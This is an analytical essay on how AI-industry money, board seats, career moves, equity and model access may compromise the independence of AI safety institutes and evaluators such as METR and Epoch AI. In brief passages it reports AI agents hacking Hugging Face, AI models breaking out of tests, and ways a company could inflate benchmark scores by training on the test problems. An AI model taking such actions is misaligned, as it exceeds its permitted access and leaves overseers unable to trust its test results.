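The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it owns part of an AI company and appoints that company's board. Olson estimates its stake at $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That was OpenAI's valuation in 2025, so the stake is probably worth considerably more now. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year.

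Even its smaller announcements describe future spending. In September 2026 it committed $60 million over three years to AI forecasting for small farmers in Asia and East Africa. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth going to*, a tracker on the EA Forum, lists this as a commitment, not cash paid, and notes that such totals may include credits and technical support.

In the most widely quoted projection, Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. If they gave away 10 per cent of it each year, that would be $37 billion, and at 5 per cent it would be $18.5 billion. The law requires private foundations to pay out 5 per cent a year but does not require donor-advised funds to pay out anything.

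AI safety institutes could grow greatly with only a small part of this. If Anthropic's employees fulfil their pledges and the company matches them, the total would be $76 billion. If 5 per cent of that were paid out each year and a tenth of the payout went to AI safety, the field would receive $380 million a year. The 11 funders in the EA Forum's digest together gave about $554 million in 2025.

There is little public evidence that much of this money has reached institutes directly. Coefficient Giving dominates Epoch AI's list of large donations. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk management decisions, and has generally been much stricter in practice. Some employees have surely given to smaller groups or anonymously, as donor-advised funds allow, but nobody has published a reliable total.

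The expected money has already affected other donors. Coefficient Giving linked its $1 billion gift to GiveWell with the "considerably more future funding" it expected for such work, and Berger said Coefficient Giving wanted to spend faster partly because of these trends. Kaufman reasoned in December 2025 that a donation would matter more before the new money arrived, so he planned to give more immediately. Institutes may therefore already be growing because of AI wealth that they haven't received. If it never arrives, some institutes will have hired too many people, though they will have received actual money, unlike some of the Future Fund's grantees, who received only promises.

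### What happens if the shares fall

Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, 40 per cent of it in one AI company, and gives away 10 per cent of its assets each year. Its annual budget is $2 billion. If the AI shares lose half their value, the $8 billion holding becomes $4 billion and the foundation has $16 billion left. Its budget falls by a fifth, to $1.6 billion.

An institute that gets 60 per cent of its income from this foundation would lose 12 per cent of its income if the foundation cut every grant by 20 per cent. For an institute with an annual budget of $10 million, the loss would be $1.2 million, enough to pay several researchers. Most institutes could survive this, especially those with savings.

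But foundations don't always cut all their grants equally. If this one had promised half its budget to other groups in multi-year grants and kept those promises, the whole $400 million cut would fall on the remaining $1 billion. Grants from that $1 billion, including the institute's, would shrink by 40 per cent, and the institute would lose 24 per cent of its income.

The institute's other donors may own the same shares. Suppose the foundation does cut its grants equally, but another fifth of the institute's income comes from employees of the AI company, who also halve their giving. The institute then loses 22 per cent of its income in all. It might have thought its income was safe because it came from dozens of people, when most of it depended on one company.

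The foundation could reduce this risk by selling most of its AI shares. If it held only $2 billion of them, the same fall would cut its budget by 5 per cent and the institute's income by 3 per cent. A charity pays little or no tax when it sells shares, so it has less reason to wait than a private investor. However, the foundation would miss out on any further rise in the shares it sold. If the shares doubled, a foundation that still had $8 billion of them could raise its budget to $2.8 billion.

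TNW argues that, because of this link, a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just when scrutiny is most needed. That depends on why the shares fall. If AI systems cause a disaster and customers abandon them, institutes will have less money when there is more to investigate. But if the shares fall because progress has stalled, the danger may also have fallen, or at least be further away, in which case the institutes can manage with less money.

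If a government capped the computing power that companies could use for training, AI shares would probably fall sharply. An institute that had helped bring about the cap, and that relied on grants paid for by those shares, would then lose income because its campaign had succeeded. A foundation that wanted to support such campaigns could protect its budget by selling its AI shares first.

### Whether the money discourages calls for restrictions

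Critics fear that institutes and donors will avoid this situation by not asking for restrictions at all. People who work at an AI company tend to believe that it does more good than harm, or they would have left. When they become rich, they may fund research that makes AI safer without slowing the company down. Institutes hoping for their money then emphasize that kind of research, and young researchers apply where the jobs are. Over time, calls to stop or slow AI development lose support without anyone intending it.

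Transformer cites an EA Forum user who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and feared that institutes taking their money would look like lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders. Transformer thinks it reasonable to suspect that little of the money will go to MIRI or to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Groups that test models or do alignment research seem much more likely to benefit. Transformer raises this problem even though its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

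Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. The lack of a grant is weak evidence for this, because a funder with no AI shares might also reject the group if it disliked the group's methods or thought a pause unrealistic. Coefficient Giving also rejected many applicants who posed no threat to Anthropic.

Karnofsky led the work on the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy announced in February 2026, which sets out the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy recommends that outside bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and it requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might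 do such reviews.

If he is right, the rule may be hard to apply. A reviewer might own no Anthropic shares and have no contract with the company but still rely on gifts from its employees, most of which Anthropic matches. The reviewer might not know where the gifts came from, because donors can give anonymously through a donor-advised fund. The rule would be almost meaningless if it allowed every nonprofit that has accepted such gifts, but excluding them all could leave Anthropic with few qualified reviewers.

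In the same post, Karnofsky argued for helping companies take "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning, and it may well be, since he works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. But someone with no shares could make the same argument on practical grounds, because companies adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down. The argument is weaker as a guide to what to do if those measures aren't enough.

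Some cases do not fit easily with the critics' account. Tallinn owns billions of dollars of Anthropic shares and funds work on speed limits and a global off-switch. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. According to thezvi, the company wants the whole industry to slow down but will not do so alone. A rule that binds every company would harm Anthropic's competitive position less than one that binds only Anthropic. Shareholders may therefore be willing to fund campaigns for general regulation while avoiding groups that attack their own company.

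Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a harsh critic of effective altruism, would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone. He also thinks the whole industry needs to be held accountable, or competition will be hard to resist. The employees' knowledge is valuable for judging technical research but less useful for deciding whether their employer should exist, a question on which they have already taken a side by working there.

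The prospect of donations may also change what institutes say before any money arrives. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that charities might become less honest to impress Anthropic's employees. Its author values that grantees in effective altruism can be unusually frank with their funders. If hundreds of groups compete for the same few thousand donors, an institute may worry that publicly criticizing Anthropic will lose it grants to rivals that keep quiet.

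Advisers will have a large influence on what the new donors fund, because most employees have little time to study charities. Shorb thinks his contacts with philanthropic advisers may matter more than his contacts with the employees. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy both offer such advice. Coefficient Giving has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, but as Transformer points out, they can't do this if they leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving. Even a large number of new donors would then add hardly any new judgement about what to fund.

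Researchers will be able to test some of these fears once the employees' grants become public. If few grants go to groups that want to halt AI, the donors may have been protecting their wealth, or they may have disagreed with those groups. Researchers could better judge which by comparing employees who have sold their shares with colleagues who kept them. If both sets of employees give to the same kinds of institute, the share price probably has little influence on their choices.

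## Board seats and staff who move between institutes and companies

Most of the money that Anthropic's employees have promised has not yet reached any institute, but people have moved between institutes and AI companies for years, and some have held posts in both at once. A board seat gives an outsider a vote on a company's biggest decisions, and a job there can bring knowledge, influence and a lot of money. Either can also give a researcher reasons to be lenient towards the company.

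### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 OpenAI was a young nonprofit. It asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join its board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

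Open Philanthropy cared more about the seat on OpenAI's board than about what OpenAI would do with its money. It regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organizations openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It hoped that working closely with one of them would make safety research more respectable, improve its own understanding of the field and help it get to know top researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy also wanted to connect OpenAI with institutes such as FHI.

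In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2 million for FHI, a fifteenth of what it recommended for OpenAI. It said the difference was partly because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. It thought OpenAI would then probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organization that worked only on reducing risk, and it was right at least that OpenAI would become important.

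Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought the $30 million was nominal for OpenAI and that its real gain was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. Critics later made a similar argument about Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. Hoffman probably underrated the money, since Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early backer, put in $38 million in its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

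Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which organizations were leading the field. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised on that question, but it would have been awkward if they had, since they worked for the applicant.

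The public knows little about what the seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI, and to review it in depth after three years. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, an EA Forum post, reports that Karnofsky later told an interviewer the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time". An anonymous defender of the grant wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that one director's influence is hard to establish. An example of a decision that Karnofsky changed would be better evidence.

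Karnofsky's influence had limits. In late 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with other early employees, partly over its approach to safety (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. If he had stayed, he would have been a director of OpenAI while his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to run its rival Anthropic.

### Helen Toner's paper

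Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and became its director of strategy. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable.

The paper proposed costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. For example, a company that publicly commits to testing its models will damage its reputation if it then skips the tests. Most of the paper was about governments, but one of its three case studies compared AI companies. The paper criticized the hype that followed ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived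 ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The paper praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Toner to discuss the paper, Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and one of Altman's concerns was that criticism from a director would make the regulator suspect deeper problems, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources.

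Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board. The sources said he told some directors that another director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had said "Helen's obviously got to go", and that McCauley disputed this. OpenAI replied that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. But while negotiating his return, he had offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

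Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, disliked the paper too. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a blog post about his later testimony, quotes him calling it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He said he had at one point supported removing Toner. In November he instead joined her, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, another independent-minded director, in dismissing Altman.

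The paper was probably not the main reason for the dismissal. Toner said in 2024 that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when he began lying to them to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that Sutskever had prepared a document for the other directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. McCauley testified about "repeated crisis events" and doubts that the board could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). All three had voted to dismiss Altman and had reason to defend the decision, but their accounts agree that they distrusted him.

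Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and within days he did. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not keep him out, which suggests that a single seat like Karnofsky's gave less influence than it appeared to in 2017.

Toner and McCauley both gave evidence in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission (Click2Houston, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). The court dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's mission, so the ruling does not settle who was right about the paper.

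Toner had conflicting obligations, as FAR.AI does when it tests models for confidential clients. Altman had a point, because directors usually keep their disagreements inside the boardroom, and Toner could raise any safety concern directly with the people running OpenAI. But the board's main duty was to see that OpenAI developed AI safely, even if that embarrassed the company, and Toner also owed the readers of her research an honest comparison. Leaving OpenAI out of the paper would have avoided the conflict but made the paper worse.

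Some people suspected Toner of favouring Anthropic because of her links with Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. The suspicion grew when it emerged that OpenAI's board had discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman. Sutskever testified that the other directors supported the idea more than he did, and that he thought Toner had suggested it. She publicly denied both claims, according to Marketing AI Institute. Her ties made bias possible, but nobody has shown that the paper's account of either company was wrong.

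The dispute does not seem to have harmed Toner's position at Georgetown. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, described the paper as evidence-based work in Axios' *Q&A* (2023) and said the centre would stay involved in such debates. Toner still worked there in August 2026, when she commented on AI models that had broken out of tests, according to CSET's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). It helped that Georgetown employed her and that OpenAI's directors were unpaid. An institute that needed OpenAI's money or models would have found it harder to dismiss the complaint.

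People from institutes and their funders have also held seats on Anthropic's board, including Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose some of the company's directors. Some critics complain that at least one director they chose has shown no visible interest in existential risk, so these critics evidently want more people from the field on the board.

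### Who has moved, and what companies pay

Reliable counts of career moves are hard to find, partly because institutes do not always publish their staff's work histories. METR, for example, lists its staff without their former employers. The table gives some moves with known dates.

| Person | From | To | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Carnegie Endowment, previously Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | January 2025 |
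| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Forethought | Early 2025 |
| Lukas Finnveden | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | Summer 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | METR | By November 2026 |

Karnofsky stopped running the funder Open Philanthropy in July 2023 and later became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He planned to study which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe and what protection they would require. After that, he went to Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with the same questions.

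Most of the others in the table worked on Open Philanthropy's own research into AI risk. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) credits much of that work to five people who have since left: Carlsmith himself, Karnofsky, Cotra, Davidson and Finnveden. Two went to Anthropic and three to nonprofits. Davidson's new employer is not the Forethought Foundation, which closed in 2024. Five people are too few to reveal a general pattern, but their moves show that researchers with similar backgrounds and worries can choose differently.

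Some researchers have moved from companies to institutes, as Barnes and Christiano did when they left OpenAI. Such researchers bring inside knowledge, but they may also still feel loyalty to their former employer or hold a grudge against it.

The pay gap is probably large, though the public figures are poor. A commenter under Carlsmith's post wrote that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000, and compared this with $184,000 for Open Philanthropy's fifth-best-paid employee in 2023. The commenter retracted the comparison after learning that the tax filing left out many of Open Philanthropy's staff. Carlsmith's own pay in either job is not public.

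Companies can also give employees shares on top of their salaries, while a nonprofit has none to give. A new employee who received a modest grant of $100,000 in Anthropic shares at the September 2025 price of $14.10 would have had about $589,000 worth at the listing price of $83. An institute would have to raise that much in donations to match this one grant.

### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

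Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers. Anthropic then hired him to help design Claude's constitution, or specification, which describes how Claude should behave. He explained his decision to join Anthropic in a long post that he showed to both employers before publishing.

He thought the job might be his best way to help humanity get through the arrival of advanced AI. Few people have tried to write down good values for a powerful new kind of mind, and he believed his training suited the task. He had written about such decisions from a distance, and he also wanted to see how a company makes them.

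The post raises the objection that a well-written constitution is useless if the AI disobeys it, and Carlsmith agrees that most of the danger comes from disobedience. He still thought the work was worth trying, and expected to find other useful things to do at Anthropic if it turned out not to be.

He then considered whether anyone worried about AI should work for a company that builds it. He believed that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it could study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, share the evidence and support sensible regulation. When he imagined the industry without Anthropic, he felt worse about the future. He admitted in a footnote that this comparison is less simple than it seems, because without Anthropic its staff would all be doing something else, perhaps at institutes.

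But his decision did not depend on Anthropic being good for the world. He thought one person could do useful work within a harmful organization, and that some people he knew were doing so elsewhere. This argument is sensible for someone whose job is clearly to make AI safer, but it is easy to abuse, since almost anyone can persuade themselves that their own contribution is the exception.

Other people want governments to stop or slow AI development, and think researchers can campaign for this better from outside the companies. Carlsmith supports such limits but also wants research on making AI safe, because a pause only gives that research more time. He added that a company can make restrictions more likely by publishing evidence of danger. But he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly hurt its business.

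He also accepted that Anthropic was hiring too many of the people who worry about AI. That can make them think alike, weaken other organizations and discourage people from criticizing the company. He joined anyway because he thought the job suited him better than its equivalent elsewhere.

As a new employee of Anthropic, Carlsmith put the chance that technology like the company's would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He wrote that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with present knowledge. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race, and wished he were more confident that it would. He had negotiated the freedom to write without Anthropic's approval on anything except his work there. He said he would regard it as a strong reason to leave if informal pressure stopped him from writing as he wished.

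### The argument about equity

Carlsmith accepted shares as part of his pay. A commenter argued that someone who has to judge whether Claude is safe enough should not stand to lose a fortune by answering no. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, which could bias his judgement or make the best choice for the world different from the best choice for a shareholder.

He said he accepted the shares partly because he could donate the money, and because he expected many effective altruists to be glad on the whole that Anthropic's employees had not refused theirs. He also wanted security, freedom in his later career and help for his family, and he openly gave weight to these selfish reasons. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave, and to reconsider whether to give up the shares as he learned more about his role.

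The argument from donations would be stronger if Carlsmith had promised to give his shares away. Another Anthropic employee in the discussion had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his shares. That employee said Anthropic matches donations of up to half of an early employee's equity, but only up to a quarter of a later employee's. Carlsmith joined too late for the higher limit. A pledge would solve only part of the problem, because a donor who wants to fund good causes still benefits when the shares rise.

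The same employee said he could not recall thinking about his shares when he argued for something that would cost Anthropic money. A reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them, which is the National Academies' reason for giving little weight to sincere denials. The employee accepted the point, but thought his friends, his secure job and his wish not to hurt colleagues' feelings biased him far more than his shares did.

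Some commenters thought that owning shares could make an employee more persuasive when he tells colleagues that a model is too dangerous to release, because they would know that he stood to lose money too. One of these commenters doubted that this works with the public, who often assume that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Outsiders would therefore trust Carlsmith more if he owned no shares.

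Carlsmith wondered whether AI companies should pay everyone, or at least their safety staff, in cash. He feared that if only safety researchers gave up equity, without equivalent cash, talented people would choose other jobs at the company. Paying safety researchers the full value in cash would avoid this and remove most of the conflict of interest. The employer would have to make that change, since one new employee cannot bring it about by refusing shares.

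### Whether insiders spread the institutes' ideas

Karnofsky and Carlsmith have each worked on a document that shapes the behavior of Anthropic or its models. Both had spent years thinking about existential risk before they joined the company. Some of that thinking very likely influenced the documents, although outsiders cannot tell how different they would be if someone else had written them.

Ideas can also spread from institutes to companies without anyone changing jobs. METR, which has worked with AI companies without becoming part of one, developed an early version of the approach in which companies strengthen their safeguards as tests reveal more dangerous capabilities. Many AI developers have since adopted policies based on it.

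OpenAI's history is discouraging for people who hope to change a company from within. In July 2023, Sutskever formed a team there to work out how to control superintelligent AI, and Leike helped to lead it. Leike left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. At the end of that year, it disbanded another team that prepared for the risks of AGI. Rosie Campbell, a member of the second team, testified that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI but that she saw none that would let her continue the work.

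In the Economist, Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had just lost a fight with the company, which may have made them more pessimistic. But what happened to the teams supports their conclusion, since the researchers lost the people and computers they needed to pursue their ideas.

A company can also use the skills of the researchers who join it for other purposes. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical post on the EA Forum, points out that Dario Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. It counts him and Christiano among the small group whose technical work made ChatGPT possible. If that is right, people concerned about safety sped up the technology they were worried about. They might answer that others would have built it a little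 later, which is much the same argument Tallinn makes for his investment.

Insiders probably spread the institutes' ideas, mainly where those ideas require little sacrifice from the company. The best evidence of real influence would be a case in which former institute staff persuaded a company to accept a large loss. OpenAI's disbanding of the two teams is evidence against such influence.

### Whether the prospect of a job softens criticism

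AI companies have sometimes restricted what former employees can say about them. OpenAI's exit agreements contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he signed only to keep his shares and had to keep the agreement secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares rather than sign. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should never have existed. Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic.

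A researcher could therefore join an institute after signing away the right to criticize a company it studied, and the institute's readers would not have known. This clearly put pressure on the researcher, through shares they had already earned.

There is less evidence about people who hope to join a company. Critics argue that young researchers at an institute know a job at Anthropic or OpenAI may pay several times as much, so they avoid offending people who could offer them one. This self-censorship would require no threats and would leave almost no trace, because the criticism would never be written down.

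The known cases do not fit the theory very well. Carlsmith published some of the harshest statements about Anthropic's dangers in the same post that announced he was joining it. Leike publicly attacked OpenAI and had a job at Anthropic within days. But both men were already well known, so a company would gain more from hiring them than it would lose by overlooking some criticism. An unknown researcher could not count on the same treatment.

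Leike's case also suggests that the effect, if it exists, may vary by company. Criticizing OpenAI did not hurt his chances of a job at Anthropic, and may have helped them. If many researchers hope to work at Anthropic, they would probably be more careful in criticizing it than in criticizing OpenAI or Meta. A study would have to measure criticism of each company separately to detect this difference.

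Carlsmith's behaviour since joining is mildly reassuring. His EA Forum profile, *Joe_Carlsmith*, lists a talk in December 2025 and an essay in January 2026, both on how human-like AI systems should be. He was already writing about how to build AI well before he joined. In the discussion of his post, a reader asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. He replied that he supported the right kind of global ban but was unsure about requiring public support, and might still sign.

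Karnofsky's case is harder to interpret. In an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post, he said that if he ran an AI company, no set level of AI capability would decide whether he paused development. He would stop if a dangerous model showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would lead to regulation or whether people would laugh and continue the race. This is a reasonable view of when a pause works, though a critic could call it convenient for someone at a company still in the race. His job also cannot be the only possible source of bias, because his wife had helped to run Anthropic for years before he joined.

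A proper test of the theory would compare what researchers wrote in the years before they joined a company with the writing of similar researchers who never applied. Applicants' names are private, so an outsider would need help from the companies or the researchers to do this.

### Friends and families

The Anthropic employee who thought his friends biased him more than his shares did may be right, since people rarely give up their friends to be impartial, though they can sell their shares. Carlsmith also worried about this, and planned to stay in touch with people whose views on AI differ from his colleagues'.

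In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected to communicate more productively with OpenAI because both were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew one another. It was probably right, but the same closeness would have made it more unpleasant for Karnofsky to tell Open Philanthropy that the partnership had failed, because he would have been criticizing his housemates' employer.

Karnofsky's marriage matters more now that he works at Anthropic. He works on the rules meant to determine when the company's models are too dangerous, while his wife is its president and her brother is its chief executive. When Anthropic hired him, it said he would report to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, which kept him from reporting directly to his wife or brother-in-law. But a strict rule could still reduce the value of his family's shares, and he would have to defend it to his relatives.

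None of this shows that Karnofsky has bent a rule in the family's favour. He warned about AI before Anthropic existed, and the Amodeis may share his views because they discussed them with him for years. An outside reviewer with no ties to the family could check whether the policy is strict enough, but would need Anthropic's permission to see the models and records it covers.

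## Access to models, free computing and paid work

An institute that takes no money from an AI company and hires none of its staff may still need the company's permission to examine unreleased models, training records or the logs of what AI agents have done inside the company. The company can refuse, because no law requires it to admit outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

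Companies that cooperate still decide how long the testing lasts. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four days. Several evaluators have adopted a standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause when he left the company, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He is not a neutral source, but SecureBio's experience supports his claim.

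Early access can also bring an institute publicity. OpenAI let Apollo Research test its o1 model before release, and Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) lists coverage of those tests in Time, The Times and other outlets. An institute that lost such access would lose publicity as well as information, and perhaps some donors.

### METR's income and its access

METR is now well funded by the standards of the field. CNBC (2026) reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced in August 2026 commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the two figures may overstate the growth in METR's annual income. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and the rest comes from donors.

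METR could probably pay for much of the computing it now gets free. Several companies have given it free access for research outside particular evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day. If the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website used as much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be $3.75 million. But some OpenAI researchers use more than $7,000 worth a day, and at that rate METR would owe nearly $44 million a year, which it could not afford for long.

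Institutes can't use donations to buy access to unreleased models, however. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early models since GPT-4, but a company that allows one test doesn't have to allow the next. METR once described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal commitments of access.

METR agrees to keep strict secrecy in return for access to models. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The policy also covers METR's relationships with AI companies and some information about its funding. These rules help METR keep the companies' trust, but they also prevent most of its staff from checking the most sensitive work.

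METR admits that its access to unreleased models and its free computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its record contains evidence both that the effect on its work is small and that it is large. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Although Anthropic had shared unpublished material for the review, METR said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't by itself mean that the risk was high, but an evaluator bent on pleasing Anthropic would not have published it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

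The Hugging Face report gives more reason for concern. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR took no payment. The report, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, was published on 26 August. OpenAI redacted information that was not public. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said the fear of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. No one had to threaten them, and their reason was public-spirited, but it would apply to every future report, so the companies could benefit from a little caution each time.

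### Epoch AI's clients and FrontierMath

Epoch AI accepts money from companies and publishes a list of its paid work, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Its clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the British government, an electricity research institute and investment firms such as Bridgewater Associates. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidize its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research.

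Before accepting a client, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full control over what it publishes, whether the work will be public and whether the client makes important decisions about AI. AI companies, which Epoch AI also measures, meet the last criterion. Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, so a client can't buy its political support. The greater danger is that a client might influence its measurements.

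The clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with OpenAI as its client. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, the best available models could solve only 2 per cent of the problems. A month later, OpenAI's new o3 model scored 25.2 per cent. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reports that Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "far better than our team expected so soon after release".

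A company that pays for a test could raise its model's score if it saw the problems beforehand, though payment alone would not help. If it also had the answers, it could train the model on both, and the model might then recall a solution that it could not have worked out. Even without training on the problems, engineers could try several versions of a model and keep the one that scored best. The usual protection is to withhold some problems from the company. If a model does much worse on those than on the others, the higher score is suspect.

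Readers of a benchmark score need to know who paid for the test and who has seen the questions. Epoch AI says it is committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements. Its client list doesn't include fees or terms of access, so readers have to look for those elsewhere.

Epoch AI's later customers make favouritism towards OpenAI less likely. In 2026 OpenAI hired Epoch AI to audit FrontierMath's data and to build software that checks answers to unsolved problems. In the same year Google DeepMind had Epoch AI test its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. If Epoch AI favoured one of these rivals, it would risk losing the other as a customer. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, also gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

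Google and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, have tried a technical way to keep test questions secret. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides first approved the test code. AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights of Google's Gemini model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) then went into an enclave, a sealed area of a computer. The enclave hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.

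This would stop a company from preparing for a test it had paid for, but it does not help the public if the company can keep the result to itself. AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and no safety score for Gemini was published.

### Evaluators that have investors

Some evaluators are for-profit businesses. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, announced in August 2026 that it had raised $40 million. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works. Apollo Research has also had outside investors since it became a public benefit corporation.

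Investors in such firms want sales to grow quickly so that they can resell their shares at a large profit. How much this threatens an evaluator's independence depends on its customers. A bank choosing between two models wants an accurate comparison and will stop paying for a bad one, while a company that sells one of the models would prefer a flattering comparison.

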